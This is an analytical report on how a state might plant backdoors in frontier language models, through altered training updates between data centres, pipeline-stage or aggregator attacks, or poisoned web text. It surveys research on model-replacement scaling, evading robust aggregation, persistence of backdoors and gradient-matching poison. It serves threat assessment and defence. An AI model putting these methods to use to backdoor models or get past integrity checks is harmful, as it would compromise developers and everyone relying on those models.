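Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the methods that the NSA told operators to find and remove with those it accepted as temporary substitutes. From this, Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Computers use these curves to agree on keys and to prove their identity. The inference is reasonable, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that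 none of them was approved for national security systems anyway.

Even if Valsorda is right, the effect on a training network would depend on how its operator set it up. Elliptic curves are used at the start of a connection, when the two ends agree on a key. A different kind of cipher then protects the data. Some MACsec links don't use elliptic curves because engineers install the same secret key at both ends in advance. Such a link would be safe from this weakness unless the system that delivers the keys depends on the affected methods.

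### Why tampering needs a timely break

A spy who only wants to read traffic can record it now and decrypt it later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt when they become able to. Under the earlier assumptions, a whole run's updates from one site would fit on 140 discs if the sites exchanged them every 500 steps. Someone who decrypted the recordings years later might be able to reconstruct much of the model, particularly if they had also captured a complete copy sent to a site that joined late. This would let them steal an old model but not put a backdoor in it.

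To tamper with an update, the attacker needs a working key while the training software is still accepting updates. The attacker does not always have to break the cryptography in seconds, because the opening stage of a connection uses two kinds of key. The two ends make a temporary key for each connection, and each end also has a long-lived signing key that proves its identity.

Suppose breaking either kind of key takes six weeks of computing. By then, a temporary key for a connection that lasted one day is useless for tampering, although it can still decrypt a recording of the traffic. A signing key that stays valid for a year leaves the attacker more than ten months to use it. They can place themselves between the sites, pose as each one to the other and set up a separate connection with both. They can then decrypt every update, change it and encrypt it again with a valid tag. A slow attack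 on a signing key, begun before the training run, could therefore be enough to alter the updates.

Valsorda advises companies to replace the key agreement first, because this protects against attackers who record traffic now to decrypt it later, and because software for it is already widely available. Replacing the signatures is harder, since a system remains vulnerable as long as it trusts even one old signing key that an attacker can break. A US executive order of June 2026 follows the same order, with a 2030 deadline for key agreement on the most important government systems and a 2031 deadline for signatures.

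A training network that has made only the first change would be protected against someone recording its traffic today, but if the undisclosed weakness affects its signatures, an attacker could still impersonate a site. Some equipment may also be difficult to upgrade. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some devices bought today may be impossible to secure later.

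## Experiments in which altered updates carried a backdoor

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an attacker who alters updates in transit could plant a backdoor in a frontier-scale pretraining run. In the closest experiments, the attacker controlled at least one machine in the training run, and the models were far smaller. These experiments show what an altered update can do once the training software accepts it, but not that an attacker with access only to the network link could produce one, even if the link were unencrypted.

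### Scaling one update to survive the average

Most of this research concerns federated learning, which can be used, for example, to train a phone keyboard's word predictor on what its users type. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of phones, each phone trains its copy on its owner's text, and the server averages the resulting changes. The server never receives the text, and in some designs it can't inspect the individual changes either, so a dishonest participant has a lot of freedom over what to send back.

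Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that one participant could use this freedom to plant a backdoor in a single round. Their method, model replacement, works by cancelling the effect of averaging. Let θ stand for the shared parameters, n for the total number of participants, uᵢ for the change in participant i's copy, and λ for a learning rate that the server applies. The server computes:

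θ_new = θ + (λ/n)·Σ uᵢ

Suppose the attacker has privately trained a backdoored model X and wants θ_new to equal it. Late in training, the honest participants' changes point in different directions and largely cancel out. The attacker's own update u then only has to satisfy:

(λ/n)·u ≈ X − θ, which gives u ≈ (n/λ)·(X − θ)

The attacker therefore multiplies the desired change by n/λ. The team's image classifier had 100 participants and a λ of 1, so the factor was 100. Their word predictor had about 80,000 participants, but the server used a λ of 800, so the factor was again about 100.

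When a developer simply averages the updates from K sites, every site takes part and λ is 1, so the factor is K. Someone altering an update in transit could add the scaled change to a genuine update, so they would not need the honest updates to cancel out. In a method such as DiLoCo, the second optimizer would change the factor somewhat.

Tampering is harder to notice when fewer participants' updates are averaged, because the attacker doesn't have to scale up the change as much. Suppose an honest update is a vector of length 1, and the attacker wants to shift the model by 0.1 at right angles to it. With 100 participants, the attacker has to add 10, which makes the update about ten times its normal length. With two sites, the attacker adds only 0.2, and the length grows to √(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02. A check on size would easily catch the first alteration but probably not the second.

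In the experiments, the backdoored classifier labelled cars as birds if they had a certain feature, such as racing stripes. The backdoored word predictor completed a particular sentence with a word the attacker had chosen. A single altered update immediately raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without affecting the main task. The backdoor's accuracy then declined as the honest participants kept training.

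Backdoors tended to last if the attacker planted them as the model converged. Honest updates are large early in training and soon overwrote backdoors planted then. This suggests that tampering with a pretraining run is more likely to leave a lasting backdoor if it happens near the end. But midtraining and post-training would still follow, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not test anything comparable to those stages.

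In the word predictor, an attacker who could alter updates needed to control 8 of the 80,000 participants to reach 50% average backdoor accuracy. An attacker who could only poison the participants' data needed 400, according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% (about 2,000), according to its results section. In the image task, 1% of participants with altered updates did as well as 20% with poisoned data.

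These ratios favour tampering, but they probably don't apply to data centres. The participants with poisoned data sent updates of ordinary size, which the server averaged with up to 99 others. With only two or four sites, averaging weakens an update much less. Poisoned web text also reaches all the sites, not just one, because the developer distributes it among them with the rest of the training data.

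### Limits on what one update can do

The basic defence against model replacement is a cap on the size of each update. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), a paper on backdoors in federated learning, calls this norm-bounding. The server shrinks any update that exceeds the limit, so no participant can dominate the average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their attack still worked well with less than the full scaling factor, so the cap has to be fairly tight. The cap also offers less protection when there are few participants. If all updates are at the limit, each of 100 participants supplies a hundredth of the average, but each of two sites supplies half.

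Robust aggregation tries to discard suspicious updates or limit their influence. The trimmed mean drops the most extreme values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and Bulyan combines the two methods.

Krum made Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack easier. The attacker only had to submit a backdoored model close to the current one, and Krum was then likely to select it as the next shared model. The attacker didn't need to scale up the model because Krum doesn't average the submitted models.

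*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) exploited the assumption in robust aggregation rules that harmful updates look different from honest ones. Its attack kept each parameter within the normal spread of honest values but nudged many parameters in a coordinated direction. The attacker controlled 12 of 51 workers and tried to make small image classifiers give a chosen label to any picture with a bright square in one corner.

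This backdoor worked more often under the three robust rules than under plain averaging. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, it worked on 81% to 95% of marked pictures under the robust rules and 7% under plain averaging. On handwritten digits, the figures were nearly 100% and 37%. Plain averaging diluted the altered updates with those of the 39 honest workers. The robust rules discarded some of the honest updates as outliers, which gave the coordinated altered updates more weight.

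Plain averaging isn't a reliable defence, though. When Baruch and colleagues allowed larger changes, the backdoor for digits worked every time under averaging too. In the photograph task, the attack also lowered accuracy on unmarked pictures under the robust rules, from 59.6% without an attack to between 52% and 56%. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect might investigate a drop of that size.

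This study also comes closest to describing an in-transit attacker. Baruch and colleagues write that the attacker might control "only the communication" between the workers and the server. They simulated corrupted workers, but the server would receive the same numbers either way, so their result should also apply to someone who can rewrite unencrypted traffic from 12 of 51 workers and has enough time in each round to train a backdoored model. That is easy for their networks, which had about 80,000 and 1 million parameters. For a frontier model, the attacker would need their own large computing cluster and would have to finish before the delay raised suspicion.

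Robust rules also need more sites than a developer is likely to have. Bulyan requires at least 4m + 3 workers to tolerate m corrupted ones, or seven workers to tolerate one. With two sites, there is no majority, so if their updates conflict, the developer has to determine which is genuine another way, for example by recomputing the updates.

### Federated learning in production and the defences of 2026

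Some researchers think this literature exaggerates the danger. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that leading attacks assumed that an attacker controlled up to 25% of participants. For Google's keyboard app, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

They tested much smaller shares of compromised participants. At 1%, simple defences such as norm-bounding kept the loss of accuracy below 1% in most settings. They also describe plain averaging as highly robust at realistic shares, which seems generous given that altered updates from 0.01% of participants reduced accuracy on one image task from 83.4% to 73.4%.

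These results are less reassuring for a developer with a few data centres. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that aim to make a model worse in general, whereas a good backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Also, an attacker who compromises one of four sites controls 25% of the participants, the share the researchers considered unrealistic for phones.

They treated systems of up to 100 organisations separately, which is closer to the situation of a frontier developer. They found that poisoned data had no effect in these systems, even under plain averaging. They argued, but did not test, that altered updates were also unlikely to be a major risk, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. That assumption is sensible for banks and hospitals facing ordinary criminals, but much weaker when the attacker is a state.

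More recent work suggests that older defences work poorly on language models. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten participants, up to four of them malicious, jointly fine-tune 7-billion-parameter models. In one set of tests, two established defences caught only 16% and 23% of the malicious updates, and both wrongly flagged about half of the honest ones. Such a defence can help the attacker, because it removes a larger share of the honest updates than of the malicious ones.

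Chen and colleagues' own defence looks for updates that resemble each other too closely. Malicious participants pursue the same goal, so their updates tend to be more alike than those of honest participants, who train on different data. In the same tests, the defence caught 95.5% of malicious updates and flagged 2.3% of honest ones. It usually kept the backdoor's success rate below 10%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. However, one attack that made a model answer harmful questions still succeeded 21% of the time, and another that made it refuse requests succeeded 18% of the time.

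The fine-tuned models also seem to have performed poorly. Their perplexity was 353 with the new defence and over 100,000 with the alternatives, so it is unclear how the results would carry over to a model people would want to use. The defence requires an honest majority, which rules it out for two sites. If an attacker alters just one update, there is no second malicious update for it to resemble.

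Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that the server in a federated system could not reliably spot abnormal updates, partly because privacy rules hide them and partly because each participant's data is different. A frontier developer that owns all the sites, by contrast, can inspect every update and give each site text from the same mixture, which should make untampered updates look more alike. None of these studies measured how much easier detection becomes under those conditions.

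### A hostile node in a pipeline

A site can hold part of a model instead of a full copy. In pipeline parallelism, the developer splits the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and gives each stage to a different machine. During training, each stage sends its intermediate results, or activations, to the next, and gradients travel back in the opposite direction.

Early attacks on this arrangement were crude. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), a malicious stage reversed the sign of the activations it passed on, or sent random noise backwards. Both attacks spoil the training, which anyone watching the model's loss would soon notice.

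In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first backdoor attack on a pipeline. They divided a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker the second. The other participants thought they were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance, but the attacker wanted it to answer dangerous requests whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

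The attacker controlled only the second stage of the model, a middle stage, and so could not read the prompts or the model's answers, or change the other three quarters of the layers. Before the shared fine-tuning, the attacker trained a private copy of the same starting model, changing only the second-stage layers until the backdoor worked. During the shared fine-tuning, the attacker gradually added the resulting parameter change to the shared model's second stage.

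A second model classified the answers to dangerous requests as safe or unsafe. With the trigger, the attacked model gave unsafe answers to 94% of the requests. Fine-tuning without an attack produced a rate of about 20%, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The backdoor therefore accounts for roughly 74 percentage points. The loss on held-out finance conversations hardly changed, so a developer monitoring only that loss would not have noticed a problem.

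The team then gave the model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on just over 60% of requests. When the attacker had added the whole change at once, at the start of fine-tuning, the same safety training erased the backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues conclude that the gradual method is more robust. They may be right, but the experiment does not rule out that the backdoor survived because the gradual changes came later, which gave ordinary fine-tuning less time to undo them.

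The 60% figure also comes from a fairly lenient test of persistence. The safety training used a tenth of the fine-tuning's learning rate, so each step changed the model less. Clean fine-tuning on similar tasks removed most of the comparable backdoors that Zhan and colleagues tested. Ersoy and colleagues describe experiments on one model and one collection of finance conversations, though they state that their attack works regardless of subject or dataset.

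They did not test any defence that monitors the pipeline while it runs. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) built one in *SENTINEL* for training among strangers over the internet. They placed trusted machines between the stages to compare each worker's activations and gradients with a running average and exclude workers that strayed too far from it. They tested it on models of up to 4 billion parameters and with up to 176 workers. It usually scored above 90% on a measure that combines the share of attackers caught with the share of flagged workers that were attackers.

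All the attacks in that study aimed to disrupt training. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that strong attacks were easier to catch and that weak ones could slip through. They considered this acceptable because weak attacks barely affect how well the model learns. That reasoning doesn't apply to a backdoor, whose designer wants the model to learn well. A running average also adapts to slow drift, so a gradual change like the one Ersoy and colleagues made might be hard to spot. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

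An attacker who can only tamper with the link between two pipeline stages would have difficulty planting a backdoor. The link carries activations and gradients, whereas Ersoy and colleagues' attacker edited parameters stored on its own machine. An attacker on the link would have to alter the gradients so that an honest stage changed its own parameters in the desired way, and no published experiment has planted a backdoor like that. Ersoy and colleagues' method would transfer more directly to training in which sites hold full copies of the model and exchange parameter changes, because an attacker could add a prepared change to an update.

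### A dishonest aggregator

An attacker who runs the central server sees every participant's updates, much as an eavesdropper on all the links would if the updates were unencrypted. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied such an attacker. In most of its tests, four clients fine-tuned a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer medical, mental health or legal questions. The attacker wanted the finished model to recommend a particular business when a user asked for a suggestion.

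The server had no access to the clients' data, which limited the attack. Zhu and colleagues first tried planting the backdoor with training examples generated by another language model. The advertisement appeared in 93% of triggered answers, but the quality of ordinary answers dropped from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. With public medical data, the success rate was only 32%. With the clients' real data, it was 95%, and quality stayed at 7.5.

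The updates helped close this gap. A gradient contains traces of the text that produced it, so the server could recover many of the words in a client's training examples. A language model then wrote realistic questions and answers from those words. Training on this reconstructed data produced success rates of 75% to 100% in the main tests, with ordinary answers about as good as before. The paper's summary reports nearly 100%, which fits most of the Llama results better than the Qwen3-8B results, several of which were between 75% and 85%. In tests on one Llama model, reconstructing text from 5% of the updates was enough for success rates of 90% or more.

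Reading traffic can therefore help an attacker design a backdoor that does little visible damage. This would probably help less in pretraining, because most of the text is public and a state can collect similar text itself. It could help more in post-training, where developers use private data.

Two privacy measures did not stop the attack. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, still left enough information to reconstruct useful text. With noise added to the updates, the reconstruction was worse and the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by about half, but the backdoor still worked on at least 95% of triggered questions. Neither measure prevents the server from changing the finished model.

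The server planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the final model just before releasing it, without altering any client's update. Zhu and colleagues chose this timing because they expected honest training to weaken a backdoor planted earlier, although they did not test that. An outsider who could read all the traffic could copy the first half of the attack, but reading traffic would not let them plant the backdoor. To do that, they would have to intercept the finished model on its way to wherever the developer kept it, or plant the backdoor earlier and hope it lasted.

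### What an outsider on the cable would lack

The table compares what the attackers knew and had in the four backdoor studies with what an outsider could expect to have if the links were unencrypted.

| Attacker | Starting model | Layout of the run | Current parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues: one or more participants | From the server | Number of participants and server's learning rate, or an estimate of their ratio | From the server, in each round joined | One round, or several for a lasting effect |
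| Baruch and colleagues: 12 of 51 workers | From the server | Number of workers | From the server, every round | Every round |
| Ersoy and colleagues: one of four stages | Public | Which layers belonged to its stage | Its own stage only | Repeated, during fine-tuning |
| Zhu and colleagues: the central server | Its own copy | Chosen by the attacker | All of them, every round | Reading during training, then one change at the end |
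| Outsider on an unencrypted link | Secret, unless stolen or intercepted | Perhaps from traffic patterns or an insider | Only with a full copy and every later update | As long as the position on the link lasts |

The layout is probably the easiest item to obtain. Ersoy and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know which layers a stage contains could, with extra work, prepare a separate change for each possibility. The scaling factor is also easy to guess when there are only a few sites. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know it could raise it each round and check how well the backdoor works, but the attacker would also need to see the resulting model.

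The model itself is much harder to get. In the federated studies, the server sent it to the attacker as part of normal training. Ersoy and colleagues argue that strangers who train together have to share the starting model, since keeping it secret from them would require cryptography that takes too much computation to be practical. A frontier developer keeps its model secret from outsiders, so a state would first have to steal a copy or capture one in transit. It would then have to apply every later update exactly as the sites did, which is more realistic when the sites rarely exchange updates.

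An attacker may not need a perfectly current copy of the model. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, a change prepared on the starting model still worked after the model had changed during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, whereas pretraining builds most of its abilities. A change prepared on an early pretraining copy might do nothing, or cause visible damage, if applied a few weeks later. No experiment has measured how quickly such a change goes out of date.

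An intruder inside a site has fewer of these problems, because the site already has the current model. The intruder can also combine the two routes. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, found that a compromised software library could turn a handful of planted samples, normally too few to have an effect, into a reliable backdoor in image classifiers.

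## Can poisoned data do whatever altered updates can do?

Someone who tampers with updates can change them in any way, whereas someone who poisons data can cause only changes that training on some text would produce. If that limit ruled out a useful kind of backdoor, a state that wanted one would have to tamper with updates, however hard it was to reach the links between sites. If poisoned text can produce similar changes, tampering is worth the trouble only if it has some other advantage.

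Altered updates can do whatever poisoned data can. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who can send updates of their choice can train on poisoned data and send the result. Suppose poisoned documents would add pₖ to the gradient at site k. Under plain averaging, an attacker who adds the sum of all the pₖ to one site's update moves the model exactly as the documents would have. Repeating this at every step reproduces the whole poisoning campaign. To compute the pₖ, the attacker needs the model's current parameters, which an outsider would struggle to get.

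### The proof in the other direction

Showing that data can imitate any update is much harder. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved this for personalised federated learning ("Byzantine" is the field's term for a participant who may send anything). In this kind of system, each participant gets their own model, and a shared model lets them benefit from one another's data. An autocompletion system might work this way, learning each user's phrasing while borrowing from everyone else's.

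Training looks for the models that minimise

Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + λ·Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

Here θₙ is participant n's personal model, Dₙ is their data, Lₙ is the loss on that data and ρ is the shared model. The second sum penalises the distance between each personal model and the shared one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In each round the server sends out ρ, and participant n replies with the gradient of their own penalty, 2λ(ρ − θₙ). An honest reply therefore depends only on how far the participant's model is from the shared one, and in which direction.

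A dishonest participant can reply with anything. The theorem covers attacks in which the replies converge to a fixed value g and the shared model converges to the attacker's target, θ*. The proof turns such an attack into a dataset in two steps.

It first replaces the false replies with a false personal model:

θ_false = θ* − g/(2λ)

A participant with this model would send exactly g once the shared model reached the target. Suppose ten honest participants each have a one-parameter model that stays at 0, and the attacker wants the shared model to be 1. The shared model settles at the average of all eleven personal models, so the attacker's personal model has to be 11. The attacker overshoots the target to outweigh the honest participants, much as model replacement scales up an update to offset the effect of averaging.

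The second step is to find data that produces the false model. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume a guarantee they call local PAC* learning (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). If a participant labels enough examples with some model, training will almost certainly give them a personal model very close to it, whatever data the others supply. Honest users would want this guarantee because it means the system eventually learns their preferences, but an attacker can also use it by labelling random inputs with the false model. In the example, the attacker would supply pairs of numbers in which the second is 11 times the first. With enough pairs, the attacker's personal model approaches 11 and the shared model approaches 1, even though the attacker carries out every training step correctly.

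The theorem also assumes a constant learning rate and a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical models, satisfy the learning guarantee.

### Tests on simple models

In linear regression, one poisoned example can move the shared model all the way to the target. But the values in that example grow with the number of participants, so a basic check for outliers could catch it.

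Farhadkhani and colleagues also attacked a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Ten honest participants had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the shared model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 poisoned images, about 3.3% of the honest participants' total. These images lay close to the point where the classifier assigns all ten digits equal probability, so their labels strongly affected its decision boundaries. Some of their pixel values were outside the permitted range, so they weren't valid images. Valid images worked equally well, but the attacker needed far more of them.

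The attack began as a series of false replies and was later converted to data. The original version failed when the penalty grew with the distance between models instead of the square of that distance. That change limits how strongly any one participant can pull on the shared model, much as a cap on update size would.

### How much applies to language models

Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that deep neural networks, which include language models, generally don't satisfy the learning guarantee. If two neurons swap places along with their connections, the network computes the same thing with different parameters, so no amount of data can determine a unique set of parameters. Their theory could still apply to a network's last layer if the other layers stayed fixed and the attacker could create inputs that produce a chosen internal representation.

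This gap may not matter much for backdoors, because the attacker wants a certain behaviour and doesn't care which parameters produce it. Farhadkhani and colleagues mention that their definition could instead focus on what the network computes, but don't prove a theorem for that case.

The theorem's other assumptions fit pretraining less well. The theorem describes the models after training has fully minimised the loss, but a language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, and a backdoor learned early may fade before training ends. The theorem also assumes that the attacker is a participant whose data the system always uses and who has a personal model trained on that data. Someone who posts text on the web has no such model and can't be sure that the text will get past the filters.

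The theorem also doesn't limit how much data the attacker may need. It guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists, and its size depends on what everyone else supplies. The theorem would hold whether the attacker needed a few hundred documents or more text than the web contains, but that difference determines whether poisoning is feasible.

The equivalence may also fail when the server uses robust aggregation. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2022 proof covers only plain averaging. They studied a rule that keeps the most mutually consistent updates and discards the rest. They measured how much the final model could change if one honest training example changed, since a model that is very sensitive to single examples may do worse on new data.

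If f of n participants are hostile, poisoned data adds sensitivity in proportion to f/(n − f). When at least a third are hostile, arbitrary updates can add at least on the order of √(f/(n − 2f)). With 5 hostile participants out of 15, the two expressions give 0.5 and 1, and with 7 they give about 0.9 and 2.6. Both omit constant factors, so they show how the gap grows but not its exact size.

Boudou and colleagues attribute the gap to two constraints on poisoners. A poisoner has to choose the data before training and can't react to what happens during it, as someone sending arbitrary updates can. Poisoned data also produces gradients of a smooth loss, which change gradually as the model changes, while arbitrary updates can change abruptly.

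The proof concerns worst cases for convex models and general performance on new data, so it doesn't directly show that altered updates plant better backdoors. It also doesn't establish that altered updates can do more harm than poisoned data when one site in four is hostile, although in simulations with 15 participants, arbitrary updates did more harm even when fewer than a third of the participants were hostile.

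### Images that imitate a malicious gradient

Other researchers have tried to build data that produces a chosen gradient. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes the attacker's options as nested sets. The largest contains every possible gradient. Within it are the gradients that some data could produce, then those that valid data could produce, and finally those that relabeling existing examples could produce. Even an attacker limited to relabeling seriously damaged small classifiers by changing 5% of the labels, though this attacker could read the model's parameters throughout training.

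In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) compared malicious gradients with images made to imitate them. At every training step, they computed a gradient that would harm an image classifier, then adjusted the pixels of some poisoned images until the images produced a similar gradient. Each image had only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical network, so the images usually couldn't reproduce the gradient exactly.

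With plain averaging, the real malicious gradients reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, when they made up just 1% of each batch. This happened with both optimizers tested. At the same 1% share, the strongest imitation made training collapse in three of four runs with simple gradient descent. With Adam, which is closely related to the optimizer commonly used for language models, the imitations only slowed training. The best accuracy fell from 67.1% to about 66.3% when 1% of each batch was poisoned, and was still above 61% when a fifth was poisoned.

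So data could do some of what the gradients did, but less reliably. The attacker also knew the current parameters and made new images at every step, which isn't possible for someone who publishes a web page months before training begins.

### *Winter Soldier*: a response missing from the training data

An attacker can also prepare such data in advance. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) reported poisoned images that made newly trained networks misclassify a chosen picture. The images worked by producing gradients in the same direction as those from malicious examples, and they didn't depend on a particular network's starting parameters.

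Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, adapted this approach to text. They wanted to help the owner of a dataset detect whether someone had trained a model on it, but the method amounts to planting a backdoor. They chose a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of up to 10. Using a model that they had already trained on clean data, they computed the gradient that would teach it to give the response after the prompt. They then searched for other texts that together produced a gradient in nearly the same direction, and measured the match with the cosine of the angle between the two:

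match = cos(g_secret, g_poison)

A match of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. To search through possible texts, the team adjusted the probability of each token at each position, then drew the final text from those probabilities.

They mixed the resulting texts into the training data of new models with different starting parameters. The smaller two, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens, and the largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion. Poison made up 0.003% of the tokens. The team counted a token of the response as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, given the prompt and the correct earlier tokens. For responses of five tokens, the results were:

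| Parameters | Response tokens in the top 20 | After further training on clean text |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 20% | 20% |
| 360 million | 80% | 80% |
| 1.4 billion | 100% | 100% |

A random token would be in the top 20 about 0.04% of the time, so the models had clearly learned something about the secret. The further training used a billion tokens of the same kind of text as before, which is a milder test than turning a model into an assistant. A model wouldn't necessarily write a token in its top 20, so these percentages aren't comparable with the attack success rates in other studies. The team does show an example of a model writing the secret response.

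The full secret never appeared in the training data, but parts of it seem to have. Fragments of what appears to be the response recur many times in the team's published sample of poisoned data. Pairing tokens from the prompt with tokens from the response worked much less well than searching for matching gradients, so the search did contribute. Putting the secret itself into the training data still worked best.

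The amount of poison again seemed to matter more than its share of the data. With about 120,000 poisoned tokens each time, the 360-million-parameter model scored 25% after training on 5 billion tokens, 25% after 10 billion and 20% after 20 billion. The first of these runs used the same model size and dose as the run that scored 80% in the table, so results probably vary considerably between secrets or runs.

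The attacker didn't need an exact copy of the victim's model. Poison made with one model size worked on the others, and poison from larger models worked better on the smallest. When the victim's tokenizer split text differently from the attacker's, the average score was still 59%.

This kind of poison would help a spy who expects investigators to search the corpus for a known payload. But the texts are mostly nonsense, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. The team did not try to make the poison look natural, and nobody knows how much of its effect would remain if they did.

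### Fluent text that changes chosen parameters

Text can make a precise change to a model and still be coherent. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training on the paraphrases would have a chosen effect on another model. They rewarded each paraphrase according to how much training on it would contribute to that effect.

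In one test, ordinary training on the paraphrases put a QR code into the parameters of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The code covered a 21-by-21 square of parameters in the output layer, where training raised some parameters and lowered others in the pattern of the code's light and dark squares. This is strong evidence that text can impose quite arbitrary changes, although the paraphrases controlled only whether each of 441 parameters rose or fell, in a model with more than 100 million.

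The choice of optimizer had the opposite effect to that in the image experiments. Thrush and colleagues succeeded when they used Adam to calculate the rewards, but failed with simple gradient descent. The results may differ because their method took the optimizer's behaviour into account, so it could find text that worked with Adam's rescaling.

The paraphraser had repeated access to the model it was trying to change, and during the test the model trained only on the paraphraser's output. A web poisoner would have to predict the state of a secret model months ahead, and the poison would be mixed with trillions of tokens of other text.

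### Where altered updates keep an advantage

Altered updates can do anything poisoned data can do, but no experiment has found a useful backdoor that only altered updates can plant. In the earlier experiments, attackers who tampered with updates mostly planted behaviours they had first taught to a private copy of the model with poisoned examples, which a data poisoner could in principle also use.

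The remaining advantages of altering updates are precision and timing. Someone who alters updates and has a current copy of the model can test a change before sending it, adjust its size and limit it to certain parameters. They can also choose when to send it, whereas a poisoner doesn't control when the model trains on each document or what state the model is in by then.

Precision probably matters most for a backdoor that takes many examples to teach, such as one that writes a different subtle flaw for each customer. Someone tampering with updates could train a private copy of the model on millions of examples and send only the resulting change in parameters, whereas a poisoner would have to get enough of those examples into the developer's corpus.

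## Which route a capable state would choose

A state that wants a crude backdoor would probably poison web text, which is cheap and requires no break-in. For a more demanding backdoor, it would probably try to get inside the developer's systems, where it would usually have better options than altering updates. Tampering with traffic between sites makes the most sense for a state that already has access to a poorly protected link and has no other way in.

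The table gives the evidence for this judgement. "Measured" means someone tested the point in an experiment or simulation, though not on a frontier model. "Inferred" means the point follows from how the systems work or from related evidence.

| Case | Access | Cost | Stealth | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, simple trigger | No break-in; about 4% of planted comments survived one open pipeline (measured) | 250 documents in the corpus, for models of up to 13 billion parameters (measured) | Normal scores on ordinary tests (measured) | High in research models (measured); in frontier models (unknown) |
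| Web text, agent command | No break-in, but far more pages (inferred) | About 500,000 documents worked (measured); smallest sufficient number (unknown) | Normal behaviour without the trigger (measured); easy to search for once someone finds one copy (inferred) | About half of single tries with the better trigger, at 4 billion parameters (measured) |
| Altered updates, unencrypted link | Equipment in the path and a current copy of the model (inferred) | High (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
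| Altered updates, encrypted link | The same, plus keys, a compromised router or a timely break in the cryptography (inferred) | Higher, and may use up a secret flaw (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Parameters altered from inside the run | A break-in or an insider (inferred) | Unknown | Loss on ordinary text hardly changed in a small model (measured) | Just over 60% after mild safety training, at 1 billion parameters (measured) |

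The measurements come from Graf et al., Souly et al., Hu et al. and Ersoy et al., and most concern poisoning. Nobody has published a test of tampering by an outsider, so its reliability is unknown, not necessarily low. A state could test this privately by training an open model across its own data centres and practising tampering with the traffic between them. The gaps in the table therefore limit public analysis more than a state's planning.

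### Timing, spillover and blame

Poisoned text can reach every developer who trains on it, not only the intended target. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The affected models may include some that the attacker's own ministries use.

A narrow trigger limits where the backdoor fires, but not which models carry it. Hu and colleagues tied one of their triggers to a single company's computers. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that requires two conditions, such as American code and the name of a certain organisation, so that it stays dormant during the developer's tests. A state could also tell its own developers which documents to remove from their training data, but more people would then know about the operation, and a leaked list would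 expose it.

The developers whose data is easiest to poison may not be the ones a state most wants to reach. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can supply a larger share of a language's web text when there is little of it. Open projects also make their data filters public. Together, these factors make smaller and more open developers easier targets than frontier companies.

Poisoning pretraining data is also risky because of the long wait before the model goes on sale. By then, the intended victim may have changed its software or bought a different company's model. An attacker who tampers with training updates can choose which model to target and in which week, but has to maintain the break-in during the training run.

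The two routes also leave different evidence. Public archives may preserve poisoned pages, but these often don't reveal who planted the text. A comment may come from a throwaway account, and activists already feed hostile text to crawlers, so a state could plausibly blame someone else. An altered update leaves no such public record, but equipment spliced into long-distance fibre or hidden code in a backbone router would implicate a small number of governments, because few others could have put it there.

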